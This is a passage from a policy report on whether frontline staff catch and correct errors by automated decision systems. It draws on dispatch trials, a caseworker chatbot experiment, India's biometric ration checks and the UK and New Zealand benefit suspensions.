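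Zerilli and colleagues also recommend that where a system clearly outperforms people at a task, the organisation should effectively bar staff from interfering with its output. This is in tension with their own legal warning. A bar could make sense for a calculation, such as adding up a household's income. It is much riskier for the whole decision, because a program can add correctly and still count funeral money as income. Their suggestion that software calculate and people exercise judgment would avoid the conflict only if staff could also correct the data going in.

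Ho and colleagues agree that evidence is needed but are more optimistic about automation. They argue that US due process already implies a duty to evaluate these systems, because an agency cannot weigh the risk of a wrong decision, as *Mathews* requires, if it has never measured how often its software and staff make one. They note that the US tax authority has evaluated its telephone help line in this way. Their proposal is compatible with Green's and has a practical advantage, since agencies can apply it to systems already in use.

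## Experiments on whether people correct automated errors

Researchers can test Green's claim that people are poor at catching a system's mistakes by deliberately giving staff wrong advice. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, did this with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. The caseworkers, who help people apply for food stamps and other benefits, had about four years' experience on average.

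### Caseworkers and a chatbot with planted errors

Between May and July 2025, each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the food stamp rules. The researchers modelled the questions on errors that auditors had found in real cases, such as unreported income and misapplied deductions, so the test was harder than everyday work. One question asked whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which the rules allowed only for elderly or disabled clients.

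Thirty-one caseworkers answered without help. The other 94 saw a suggested answer beside each question that appeared to come from a chatbot. The researchers chose every suggestion in advance to control how often the chatbot was wrong. It was right 53% of the time for some caseworkers and always right for others. Someone guessing would have been right 20–25% of the time.

| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
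|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Even a poor chatbot helped caseworkers a little on average, but its incorrect suggestions made them less accurate. Gosciak and colleagues separately analyzed 35 questions on which some caseworkers had seen an incorrect suggestion. Caseworkers got 38% of these right without a chatbot, 73% with a correct suggestion, and 20% with an incorrect one. Incorrect suggestions therefore nearly halved accuracy. On easy questions, which at least three-quarters of unaided caseworkers got right, they cut it by about two-thirds. That last figure is rough because only four of the 35 questions were easy, but it is a clear case of automation bias. Many caseworkers who could have answered correctly followed the chatbot instead.

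Since 20% of answers were still correct, caseworkers can have followed the chatbot's wrong advice in at most 80% of cases. Some of that 80% were probably wrong answers that the chatbot hadn't suggested. The caseworkers estimated that they followed about 70% of all suggestions, right or wrong.

A large average gain can coexist with this kind of harm. If caseworkers used a chatbot on 1,000 questions like these 35, it might be right 85% of the time, as a real chatbot for caseworkers was on the study's questions. If the effects stayed the same, the 850 correct suggestions would add about 298 right answers, and the 150 incorrect ones would remove 27. An agency would be sensible to accept that tradeoff, but 27 clients would get a wrong answer from a caseworker who would have been right without the chatbot. An agency that tracks only average accuracy would never identify those clients.

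Caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between how accurate they thought it was and its actual accuracy was only 0.04, and they agreed with a poor chatbot about as often as with a good one. Some caseworkers tended to agree and others did not, whatever the quality of the advice. They also rejected a lot of good advice, scoring only 65% on hard questions even when the chatbot was always right. If staff disagree with software this indiscriminately, an organisation cannot assume that each disagreement points to an error.

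The caseworkers in this experiment had no facts that the chatbot lacked, whereas in Omega Young's case one phone call could have established that she was in hospital. But four of the test questions, including the one about medical travel, had answers that depended on the client's circumstances. Caseworkers did worse on these than on the rest, with or without suggestions. Realising that a fact about one person changes the outcome may therefore be harder than it appears from the Young case.

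The suggestions saved almost no time either. Caseworkers typically took 37 seconds per question with them and 38 without. More than a third of participants failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions carefully. The researchers reasonably kept these participants in the main analysis because real caseworkers are distracted too. Excluding them gave similar results.

Gosciak and colleagues are now testing whether it helps to show the exact policy text behind each suggestion. They also suggest that caseworkers should perhaps not use a chatbot at all for questions with serious consequences, such as eligibility. These caseworkers advise clients but do not decide claims. If one wrongly tells a client that she does not qualify, the client may never apply, and the agency will have no refusal on record to correct.

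### Cardiac arrest alerts

Emergency dispatchers, unlike those caseworkers, can act on their own judgment immediately. Many dispatch centres use a scripted protocol, in which the caller's answers to set questions determine the response. A randomised trial published in 2013 tested adding dispatchers' own impressions to this protocol as an early alert. As a result, calls about cardiac arrest spent less time in the dispatch centre. This resembles provisional relief, since help can start on a suspicion while the questions continue.

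*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of software that alerts dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests, run in Copenhagen from September 2018 to December 2019. A dispatcher who recognises that someone's heart has stopped can tell the caller how to give chest compressions until the ambulance arrives. The software transcribed each call and calculated every second how likely it was to concern a cardiac arrest. When the score passed a threshold, the dispatcher saw an alert in a randomly chosen half of the calls. In the other half, the software recorded the alert but did not display it.

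The researchers analysed 654 calls in which the software had raised an alert and a national registry confirmed the arrest. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests when they could see the alert and 90.5% when they could not, a difference that chance could easily explain. They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest either way. The software took about 1.4 minutes, so dispatchers could have saved roughly 20 seconds by acting on every alert at once. In 22 calls, the dispatcher did not recognise the arrest despite a correct alert on the screen.

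Dispatchers had some reason to ignore the alerts, because more than four out of five were false. The software also gave no explanation that a dispatcher could check, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out. Blomberg and colleagues estimated that if dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or 28 for each additional arrest. Obeying every alert may be a good use of crews on an ordinary day, since it would have increased lights-and-sirens dispatches by only 2.7%. During British Columbia's heat dome, when some callers were told that no ambulance was available, the same policy could have delayed help for other patients.

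The main analysis of the Copenhagen trial left out false alerts, so it measured how dispatchers responded when the software was right. Dispatchers gave a full cardiac arrest response to about two-thirds of the calls with false alerts. The researchers report this figure for both halves of the trial combined, so it does not show whether seeing a false alert made that response more likely.

A wrongful exclusion is also a different kind of error from a false alert. The equivalent in Copenhagen was a failure to alert dispatchers to a real cardiac arrest, which happened in about 15% of the 1,110 arrests among the calls the software processed. The trial could not show whether dispatchers became less watchful when no alert appeared, because the researchers randomised only calls that had triggered an alert.

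The software processed only three-quarters of calls because the servers were too small and kept going down. A dispatch centre that depended on such a tool would sometimes have to work without it, quite possibly when call volume was highest.

### Choosing between waiting patients in Sweden

Few randomised trials have tested dispatch software. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, classified five studies as dispatch support, and only one was a randomised trial. The recent trial most relevant to overrides is MADLAD, which Spangler, Morelli and colleagues ran at two Swedish dispatch centres between February 2021 and December 2024 and reported in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (2026).

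MADLAD studied how dispatchers assign ambulances during a shortage, which an override cannot remove. When an ambulance became free and at least two low-priority patients were waiting, the dispatcher had to choose who got it. A statistical model scored each patient using the call notes and the answers to the nurse's questions. In a random half of these situations, the dispatcher's screen marked the patient with the highest score and showed whether the model's confidence was high or low. The dispatcher then conferred with the nurses who had taken the calls and could choose someone else.

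To check the choice, the researchers used the National Early Warning Score, which combines vital signs such as pulse, temperature and level of consciousness. They counted a decision as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient who turned out to have the highest score, or to one of those tied for it. Across 1,245 situations, the results were as follows:

| Method of choosing | Correct decisions |
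|---|---|
| At random | 55.7% |
| Dispatchers and nurses alone | 62.5% |
| Dispatchers and nurses who could see the model's choice | 68.3% |
| Always following the model (estimate) | 72.2% |
| Following it only when its confidence was high (estimate) | 71.8% |

Dispatchers who could see the model's choice improved on random choice by almost twice as much as those who could not. But the result is fragile. If the model had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear about one time in 20 (p = 0.047). Spangler and colleagues warn that changing the random numbers used to fill in missing vital signs could determine whether the result is statistically significant. They also stopped the study before reaching the planned 1,500 situations because one of them had to include it in a doctoral thesis.

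Dispatchers followed the model's choice in 80.9% of cases. They were correct in 68.3% of cases, but would have been correct in 72.2% if they had always followed the model. The difference comes entirely from the 19.1% of cases in which they overrode it, where the model's choice would have been correct about 20 percentage points more often than theirs. This supports Green's warning that people who depart from a recommendation often replace it with a worse one. The dispatchers also made little use of the confidence indicator. They followed the model 81.7% of the time when its confidence was high and 80.3% when it was low, although its choice was correct in 78.5% of high-confidence cases and 67.4% of low-confidence cases.

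The trial does not show that dispatchers should never override such a model in a heatwave, because it left out the cases in which dispatchers were most likely to have information the model lacked. Before each comparison, dispatchers had to exclude situations in which conditions at the scene affected the decision, such as a patient outdoors at risk of hypothermia. A patient in a 36°C flat without power would probably have been excluded for the same reason.

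The typical time from starting a comparison to sending the ambulance fell from 202 seconds to 96 when the model's choice was on screen. The researchers had not planned to analyse this, so the finding needs confirmation. The time saved is also small next to the chosen patient's total wait, which was 29 minutes with the model and 32 without. Nearly all of that wait was for an ambulance to become free.

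Dispatchers seem to have liked having a recommendation. The group with the model ended up with 660 situations and the group without it with 585, and the researchers suspect that some dispatchers repeated the comparison when the first attempt gave them no advice. In Copenhagen, the problem was that staff ignored correct alerts, possibly because those alerts interrupted a conversation and were usually false, whereas the Swedish dispatchers had to choose somebody anyway.

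### Fingerprint checks for food rations in Jharkhand

In the dispatch trials, staff could always reject the software's output. Shopkeepers who sell subsidised grain in Jharkhand, an eastern Indian state where about 28.6 million people depend on ration shops, had much less freedom to do so. The state began requiring customers to prove their identity through Aadhaar, the national identification system, usually with a fingerprint scan. If the scan did not match the stored record, the sale could not go ahead.

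Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) studied these reforms in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*. They tested the scans with a randomised experiment, in which some areas received the new requirement before others. They studied a later reform, known as reconciliation, through a natural experiment, a change that researchers observe but do not assign at random. Under reconciliation, the state used the electronic sales records to decide how much new grain each shop should get. Corruption fell during the reforms, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point. That figure shows the scale of the exclusions but not how long each one lasted before it was corrected.

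The economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors dispute how Muralidharan and colleagues summarised these findings. According to Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, both teams found that compulsory scans on their own caused "pain without gain". Neither team denies that eligible households lost food, but they disagree about reconciliation. Muralidharan and colleagues credit it with reducing the diversion of grain, though it also increased exclusion. Drèze and his co-authors reply that reconciliation was short-lived and does not change the overall conclusion. The randomised evidence favours Drèze's team on the scans. The evidence on reconciliation is weaker because other things may have changed at the same time.

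In Rajasthan, shopkeepers could sell grain using a paper register when a scan failed, but Jharkhand had not yet allowed this when Scroll.in reported on the early months of the system. Drèze analysed government data for Jharkhand's Ranchi district and found that cardholders had received only 49% of their entitlement of five kilograms of grain per person per month. Shopkeepers may have kept some of the missing grain for themselves, so failed scans may not explain the whole shortfall.

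A Jharkhand shopkeeper might have served the same woman for years and would catch the error within seconds, but he would still have no authority to sell her the grain. In terms of the five steps of correction, she would learn of the exclusion, reach someone and have the error recognised almost at once. The process would stop at the decision, so more training in how to question software would not help either of them.

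Governments had a reason to deny shopkeepers this authority, since a dishonest one could record sales to people who never came and keep the grain. A paper register would make this fraud possible again, but only for sales recorded on paper, and inspectors could later check those entries against the customers' accounts. In a later summary of a decade of research on biometric checks, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar put safeguards against exclusion first among their recommendations, including ways to serve people offline.

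India has since extended identity checks to other parts of the system. Scroll.in has reported that an October 2024 order in Jharkhand added a one-time code linked to Aadhaar for people making changes in the ration system. Someone who has lost the phone that receives the code could be unable to correct the record that excludes them. Mothers collecting food from childcare and nutrition centres must now pass a facial recognition check. Tyagi, writing for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, describes cases in Bihar, Jharkhand and Karnataka in which the software could not match a mother's face to her old photograph and her child lost a place on the welfare rolls. Her article is commentary and not an experiment, so it cannot show how common such cases are.

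### Queues, discipline and danger

The Los Angeles test isolates the effect of wrong advice on a person's answer well, because random assignment and planted errors rule out most other explanations. But the caseworkers had no callers waiting and lost nothing by getting a question wrong. A utility agent with 40 calls on hold would have less time to question the advice on the screen, which might well make automation bias worse, though this test cannot show by how much.

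MADLAD took place in real dispatch centres during shortages, but it may have missed the busiest moments. About 12,650 eligible patients waited more than 30 minutes for an ambulance, which usually indicates a shortage, yet dispatchers entered only 4,207 patients into the trial. Many of the others may not have qualified. If dispatchers also skipped the extra step of entering patients when they were under the most pressure, the results apply better to moderately busy shifts than to a heatwave.

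Neither dispatch trial measured the fear of punishment. The Swedish protocol explicitly allowed dispatchers to choose a different patient, and in Copenhagen they could ignore an alert. Staff who had to defend every departure from the system would presumably follow it more often. That would have improved decisions in MADLAD, because the model was usually better than the dispatchers when the two disagreed. It would do harm in a case like the Grayson disconnections, where the software was wrong and the customer on the phone could have explained why. Whether pressure to comply helps therefore depends on how often the system is right and whether staff have information it lacks.

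For ethical reasons, researchers also cannot plant mistakes in emergency calls as they can in a quiz, and Spangler and colleagues restricted their trial to low-priority patients to avoid putting others at risk. The experiments therefore provide little direct evidence about the decisions that matter most in extreme heat. An agent who hears a confused, breathless customer may become more willing to override the automated decision, or may freeze and ask a supervisor.

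Studies of this kind also tend to measure either whether staff catch an error or what happens when they have no power to correct it. An organisation needs to know both, because staff can correct an error only if they recognise it and have the authority to reverse it. If they recognise half of the wrongful exclusions they handle and have authority to reverse half of those, they correct only a quarter. Full authority would raise that to half, but to correct more they would also have to recognise more errors.

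A utility could separately test whether agents spot mistakes and how needing approval affects their corrections, without putting anyone in danger. It could first give agents closed case files, some containing known mistakes, and count how many they find within a time limit. In mild weather, it could then let randomly chosen teams restore power without a supervisor's approval while the other teams escalate as usual. Comparing the teams would show how much time the approval step adds and how many customers have their power restored when they aren't entitled to it.

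## Records of overrides and wrongful exclusions in working services

Researchers can also study overrides that staff have made in working services. A 2007 study did this with a year of records from the London Ambulance Service, where software used fixed rules to turn a caller's answers into a response code. Call-takers could raise the code if they thought it was too low.

### Upgraded calls in London

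The three most urgent codes in the Medical Priority Dispatch System software are, in rising order, Charlie, Delta and Echo. If call-takers notice danger that the scripted questions miss, the patients they upgraded from Charlie to Delta should have been sicker than those they left at Charlie. The researchers checked whether ambulance crews found the patient in cardiac arrest, and whether the crews decided that the patient needed urgent transport to hospital.

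The odds of urgent transport are the number of patients who needed it divided by the number who did not. The odds for upgraded patients divided by the odds for the others gave an odds ratio of 0.89. A ratio above 1 would mean that upgraded patients needed urgent transport more often, but at 0.89 they needed it slightly less often, if anything.

The estimate is very imprecise, though. Its 95% interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.34 to 2.33. If 10% of the patients left at Charlie needed urgent transport, the share among upgraded patients could be anywhere from 4% to 21%. At the top of that range, call-takers would be picking out patients at about twice the risk of those left at Charlie, which would be a valuable skill. For cardiac arrest the odds ratio was zero, which suggests that no upgraded patient had one, but the interval extends to 41. The results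 for upgrades to Echo were no more precise. The odds ratio for urgent transport was 1.17, with an interval from 0 to 7.12.

The researchers concluded that their results contradict the belief that call-takers can tell when a patient needs more than the code provides. The figures don't support that conclusion, because they could arise whether call-takers were good at this, bad at it or no better than chance. The researchers also had ties to the protocol's owner, which has an interest in evidence that staff should follow it.

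The outcome measures may also miss good upgrades. If a faster ambulance reaches an overheated patient before she collapses, the crew may not need to rush her to hospital, and the upgrade will look unnecessary in the records.

### Deaths after low-priority calls in Denmark

A Danish audit, *Preventable deaths following emergency medical dispatch* (Andersen, Johnsen and colleagues, 2014), worked backward from patients' deaths. It covered 18 months of emergency calls in three regions with three-quarters of Denmark's population. Staff placed 94,488 callers below the top priority, and 192 of them died on the date of the call. Forty of these cases had too little information to assess. For the other 152, three outside specialists read the medical records, listened to recordings of the calls and judged whether a more urgent response could have prevented the death.

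The panel found 18 deaths that a different assessment might have prevented, and none that it would definitely have prevented. In 13 of the 18, staff had either not used the dispatch protocol or used it incorrectly. In one of these cases, a son found his 77-year-old mother on the floor. He told the call-taker that she might have a broken arm, and twice mentioned severe difficulty breathing. The call-taker sent a lower-priority ambulance for a possible fracture, and the woman was in cardiac arrest when it arrived.

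In the other five cases, the call-taker had acted reasonably on what the caller said, so perfect compliance with the protocol would still have left some patients at the wrong priority. A nurse followed the protocol for a 62-year-old woman whose breathing was gradually getting worse, and could hear her talking and shouting in the background. The woman went into cardiac arrest soon after the crew arrived.

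Thirteen out of 18 is weaker evidence against departing from protocol than it looks, because the audit did not measure how often call-takers departed from it among the 94,336 people who survived the day. If they did so in most calls, 13 out of 18 would be unremarkable. The panel also knew that every patient had died, which can make a warning sign seem more obvious than it was during the call. The audit left out the 39% of calls to the three centres that had no valid identity number or priority code on record.

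The Danish protocol is also a guide that nurses and other health workers apply themselves, so these were not overrides of an automated decision. The case of the 77-year-old woman shows a different benefit of structured questions. A script that requires call-takers to ask about breathing in every call makes it harder for them to decide the problem is a broken arm and stop listening for anything worse.

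### A software fault in a child-welfare office

To judge whether an override was right, a researcher needs to know what the correct output would have been. A fault in a scoring tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made that possible. Since August 2016, staff on the county's child-welfare hotline have seen a statistical score from 1 to 20 when they decide whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. The tool uses county records to predict whether authorities will later place the child outside the home or receive another report. If the score for placement risk is 18 or above, the screen labels the investigation "mandatory", and staff need a supervisor's approval to close the case.

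For some time after the launch, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores that staff should have seen and compared them with those shown on screen. They analysed 11,802 reports, excluding those that the law required staff to investigate.

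The clearest result is that, among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. When the correct score would have triggered the mandatory label, staff investigated at about the same rate whatever the displayed score, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

Staff were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They overrode the mandatory label, by not investigating, in 43% of the cases where it was wrong, against 34% of all cases with the label. The difference was modest, and below the top band of scores there was little sign that staff corrected overestimates. Needing a supervisor's approval did not stop overrides, although the data do not show how long approval took.

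De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for this performance. Staff had heard the call and could still see the correct history in the county's records. They had also learned to screen cases before the score existed. Newer staff who have always worked with a score may check the records less readily.

The study compares staff decisions with a corrected prediction, which could be wrong about a particular child. A further check partly addresses this. Among the investigated cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, more than half of the underestimated ones led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. But the social workers who decided on services may have seen the same family history, so this evidence is not fully independent.

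Staff could also correct for a wrong score without realising it was wrong. Someone who reads a long history of neglect may investigate without asking why the score is only 12. Good decisions in individual cases therefore did not lead staff to the faulty queries that caused the errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that staff might have spotted the fault if the screen had displayed the inputs behind each score.

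### Morning and afternoon meetings

Staff can also limit a system's influence by working much as they did before. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied a large county in the western United States that introduced a similar score in December 2021. There, a supervisor and up to three caseworkers decide together whether to investigate each report. Because of a technical constraint, the county could show the score in morning meetings but not afternoon ones, which created a natural experiment.

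The score seems to have had small effects. Teams with access to it investigated somewhat fewer low-risk reports and were more likely to assign low-risk cases to a less intrusive form of assessment. It did not lead them to investigate more high-risk reports. The effects faded over time even though teams consulted the score more often. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff may have learned from the score, learned to disregard it, or been right to trust it less as its accuracy declined.

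These results need caution because the paper contradicts itself about its method. It says it compares the change in morning decisions after the launch with the change in afternoon decisions, which would remove any fixed difference between the two. Its limitations section then says that unreliable timestamps made this comparison impossible. The evidence therefore rests largely on differences between mornings and afternoons after the launch, when morning teams investigated 48% of cases and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was the same. If the meetings differed that much for other reasons, a small effect of the score is hard to isolate. Vaithianathan has also helped develop models of this kind.

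Haim and Vaithianathan propose that high-risk reports be investigated unless the team overrides this default and records why. They see a dilemma for agencies, because staff may ignore an optional score but have less freedom to correct an enforced one. The model is designed to exclude the new allegation, so a child with no earlier record can receive a low score however serious the report. Enforcing low scores as well as high ones would therefore be dangerous.

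### Why staff did better in Allegheny County

The four studies measured different things, but some of the contrast between them probably reflects the work itself:

| Service | System | What staff had beyond its output | Time for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| London ambulances | Fixed rules | The caller's tone and anything said outside the script | During the call |
| Danish ambulances | A guide that staff apply themselves | The whole conversation | About 3.5 minutes from answering to dispatch |
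| Allegheny County | Statistical score | The correct records and the new allegation | Enough to inspect the records |
| Western US county | Statistical score | Past records and the new allegation | At most 15 minutes on average |

A worker in Allegheny County could find the missing history by opening another screen. A London call-taker had much less additional information, because the software had already used the caller's answers and the remaining clue might be a strained voice. Swedish dispatchers also had little information beyond what their model used, and when they overrode its ranking of waiting patients, their choices were usually worse than the model's.

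Staff who correct wrongful exclusions mostly check facts, such as whether a household has paid its bill, whereas Green's evidence is about predictions. For a benefits office or utility, the encouraging Allegheny results therefore matter more than the discouraging London ones. Judging which caller is in most danger from the heat is closer to the London task, and structured questions may help with it.

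More time may not make checking easier. Teams in the western county had several minutes per case and the records in front of them, but the score still changed little. None of the four studies varied the time available, so they cannot show how much accuracy staff lose with one minute instead of fifteen.

### The UK child benefit suspensions

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. In August 2025 it began matching its records against Home Office flight data to find parents who seemed to have left the country. The match used a fixed rule intended to identify absences of more than 12 weeks, according to *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, the release that accompanied an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. HMRC stopped the payments before asking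 families to prove that they were eligible.

The travel data often omitted return journeys, so families in Northern Ireland who had come home through airports in the Republic of Ireland appeared never to have returned. The Detail's *HMRC 'urgently reviewing' flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* found the same problem among parents in England who had taken short trips abroad. In a 2024 pilot, HMRC checked early on whether the parent still appeared in UK payroll records. It dropped this early check for the full rollout and had suspended 23,794 claims by October.

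Problems began to emerge in mid-October. HMRC first said it was confident that most of the suspensions were correct, in a response reproduced in Revenuebenefits' *HMRC child benefit checks*. The Guardian and The Detail, a Northern Irish news site, made the errors public later that month. Within two to four weeks of the problems emerging, HMRC brought back the payroll check, restored some payments automatically and let parents confirm their eligibility by phone. Until then, most had received a questionnaire with 70 questions, according to The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*.

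Estimates of how many families lost payments wrongly have changed repeatedly, partly because different figures count different things:

| Date | Number of the 23,794 | Share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | 3,673 | 15% | Claims that HMRC had confirmed as eligible so far |
| End of December 2025 | 17,048 | 72% | Claims with payments running again |
| April 2026 | About 14,000 | 59% | Claims that HMRC had confirmed as eligible |

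The Detail's *'Deeply troubling': 63% of parents wrongly targeted* traces the October figure to a letter to Parliament's Treasury committee. That article later put the proportion of wrongful suspensions at 63%. The December figure comes from PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026). Some of the 17,048 may have had their payments restored before HMRC established whether they were entitled to them, so the figure may include ineligible families. The National Audit Office's 59% is the better measure of wrongful exclusion, although it may miss eligible parents who gave up on proving their case.

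The process improved within weeks, but many families waited longer for their money. More than a quarter of the suspended claims were still unpaid at the end of December, though some of those may have been ineligible. A family whose payments stopped in August and resumed at the end of December would have waited at least four months. HMRC's performance measures mainly tracked whether the checks caught ineligible claims, so they show little about how many families waited that long.

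The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that HMRC estimated gross savings of £60 million from the operation. That was less than half the £128 million HMRC had initially assumed for the year, but about £14 for every pound spent. HMRC handled over 22,500 calls, almost one for each suspended claim. By April 2026 it had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation, an average of about £63 each.

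When HMRC relaunched the checks in March 2026, it let parents send evidence online and gave them a month to respond before it stopped any payments. This moved the checks from one of the four arrangements for correcting errors, reversing suspensions afterwards, to another, reviewing cases beforehand. HMRC still expects to save £366 million over the five years to 2029-30, so it evidently does not think it needs to suspend payments without notice to catch fraud.

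### New Zealand's two failures

In March 2026 New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development started annual checks, required by a 2025 law, on about 330,000 people who receive certain payments. Under a fixed rule, anyone who doesn't return the form in time, or doesn't provide the required information, loses the payment. The ministry's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) describes two separate failures that caused wrongful suspensions.

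The first case involved the Winter Energy Payment, which helps people with heating costs. The government had not intended the new checks to interrupt this payment for pensioners and veterans, but the law did not include that exception. The ministry's software applied the law as written and suspended the payment for 16,270 people who had not completed a check on another payment.

Winter payments began on 28 April, and on 30 April a member of staff asked why some clients had lost them. The Otago Daily Times article *Review into benefit botch-up finds payment errors of $2.5m* reports that staff and clients kept raising the problem for three months, and that each time the answer was that the system was operating as intended. That was technically correct. The ministry treated the queries as individual cases, and its senior leaders did not hear about the problem until 13 August, 105 days after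 the first query.

Once the ministry knew about the error, it could correct it for everyone together. Work and Income, the ministry's benefits service, told those affected in its *Winter Energy Payment update* that it had restarted their payments and that they did not need to do anything. This removed the need for thousands of separate complaints. The ministry restarted the payments before its review recommended amending the law, so the law's wording evidently did not absolutely prevent it from paying people. Staff had recognised the error within two days, and nearly all the delay arose because puzzled caseworkers had no way to reach someone who could question the rule.

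The second failure was a backlog. The ministry expected about a third of people who responded to report a change in their circumstances, but around 80% did. Only about 46% of forms came in digitally, according to Waatea News' *MSD KNEW WITHIN TWO DAYS*. Staff could not keep up, and some payments stopped on the expiry date while completed forms were waiting to be processed. Automatic warnings that payments were about to stop led to more calls, and a software update disrupted the emails meant to notify clients of new letters. The ministry cleared the backlog in mid-August.

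The Otago Daily Times' *Pensioner left distressed after double MSD botch-up* describes how both failures affected Tom Evison, 84. He took his documents to a service centre on 21 July, a week before the deadline. On 25 July he received a letter dated 21 July telling him his payments would stop because he had not confirmed his circumstances. They stopped on 28 July, leaving him about $200 short for the fortnight, which he described as a week's groceries. The ministry paid him back the following week.

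The review found that the backlog had led to wrongful suspensions for 2,460 people on main benefits and 11,990 people receiving supplementary payments, such as help with housing or disability costs. Their average arrears were NZ$390 and NZ$140 respectively. Together with the 16,270 winter payments, these make up the "more than 30,000" payments in the Otago Daily Times report. The number of people is smaller, since someone like Evison could be in two groups. Some suspensions ended before the next payment was due, so those clients lost no money.

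These totals may be incomplete. The headline of a later Otago Daily Times article, *More beneficiaries may have had payments wrongly suspended*, adds that the ministry would not say how many.

### Separating software errors from backlogs and bad rules

News reports often describe such cases as failures of automation, but better software would have prevented only some of the harm:

| Failure | Immediate cause | What would have prevented most of the harm |
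|---|---|---|
| UK child benefit | Incomplete travel data, without an early payroll check | Checking payroll records and contacting parents before suspending payments |
| New Zealand winter payments | A missing exception in the law | Acting on the first staff query |
| New Zealand backlog | Too few staff for the number of forms | More staff, or no suspension while a completed form is waiting |

Staff were slow to clear the backlog, and a fixed expiry rule meant that people lost income because of the delay. The Public Service Association, the union that represents ministry staff, blamed job cuts and a rushed law. In *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026), it warned that more automation with less oversight could cause errors on a larger scale. The union has an interest in protecting jobs, but its complaint about staffing is consistent with the review's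 finding that the ministry badly underestimated the workload. A program that checked whether a form had arrived before stopping a payment would also have helped, so some extra automation might have reduced the harm.

An organisation that records all three kinds of failure as "system error" cannot tell whether to retrain staff, hire more, repair the data or change the rule.

### What an override rate can hide

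Organisations may want to judge an automated system by how often staff override it. The rate is easy to calculate but ambiguous, because two very different offices can produce the same figure. Suppose that each of two offices makes 10,000 automated exclusions a year and staff override 100, all of them correctly:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful exclusions | 110 | 800 |
| People affected who reach a member of staff | 108 | 400 |
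| Errors that staff recognise | 104 | 200 |
| Errors that staff have authority to reverse | 100 | 100 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| People still wrongly excluded | 10 | 700 |

Office A has accurate software and a working channel. In Office B, half of the remaining cases drop out at each of three stages, so only one wrongful exclusion in eight gets corrected. If Office B answered its phones faster, its override rate would rise, and a manager might wrongly conclude that the software was getting worse.

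A high override rate is also hard to interpret. Staff in Allegheny County overrode a third of the mandatory labels, yet the share of investigations that led to new services for the family rose from 18% to 21% after the county began using the tool. The tool may well have helped even though staff often rejected its advice. Some rates also depend on what researchers count as the default. For the St. Louis homelessness records, they had to infer the usual placement.

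A reversal rate, the share of complaints or appeals that succeed, has a different weakness, which is that it leaves out people who never complain. If 100 of 1,000 excluded people complain and 60 of them win, the reversal rate is 60%, but the share of all exclusions that were wrong could be anywhere from 6% to 96%, depending on how many of the other 900 were wrongly excluded. Some of those 900 probably knew they were not entitled to the service, while others may have been too ill, confused or discouraged to complain.

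Timing can also distort the figures. HMRC calculated the 15% it reported for the end of October by dividing the number of claims it had already confirmed by the number it had suspended, including those still awaiting a decision. The eventual figure of 59% was almost four times as high. An organisation that publishes an early figure should also give the number of undecided cases.

Leaders who rely on complaints can also sincerely deny that anything is wrong. In August 2026 a member of New Zealand's Parliament asked Prime Minister Christopher Luxon whether he was confident that automated decisions and mandatory reviews had not led to wrongful cuts in main benefits. He said yes, according to the Otago Daily Times article *Another bungle over benefits*. About a week later the ministry confirmed that some people had lost payments, but it could not say how many because the information was in individual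 files. Staff then had to check 51,000 files by hand.

Checking a random sample of decisions that nobody challenged would be much cheaper. If an office made 9,900 unchallenged exclusions and an independent reviewer found 10 errors in a random sample of 200, the best estimate would be 5%, or about 495 wrongful exclusions. Because the sample is small, the true figure could plausibly lie between about 240 and 890. Even 240 would be a serious problem that an override rate of 1% did not reveal. The reviewer would need to look beyond the data the software used, for example by calling the family, because a file with a missing return flight can look consistent on its own.

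## What frontline staff say about overriding

An override rate also does not show why staff did not override a wrong output. They may have missed the error, lacked the time to deal with it, or expected trouble if they disagreed. Researchers have tried to find out by interviewing staff, watching them work and recording their meetings.

### Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, software in Poland's job centres used fixed rules to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. People in Profile II could apply for the widest range of help, including training and subsidised jobs, but could lose all their entitlements if they did not cooperate. People in Profile III did not have to look for work, but had restricted access to help. The software's result was only advisory, and clerks could change it.

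AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports early statistics indicating that clerks overrode just under 1 in 100 of the profiling software's results. If the software had given even 5 in 100 people the wrong profile, clerks would have corrected at most a fifth of those errors.

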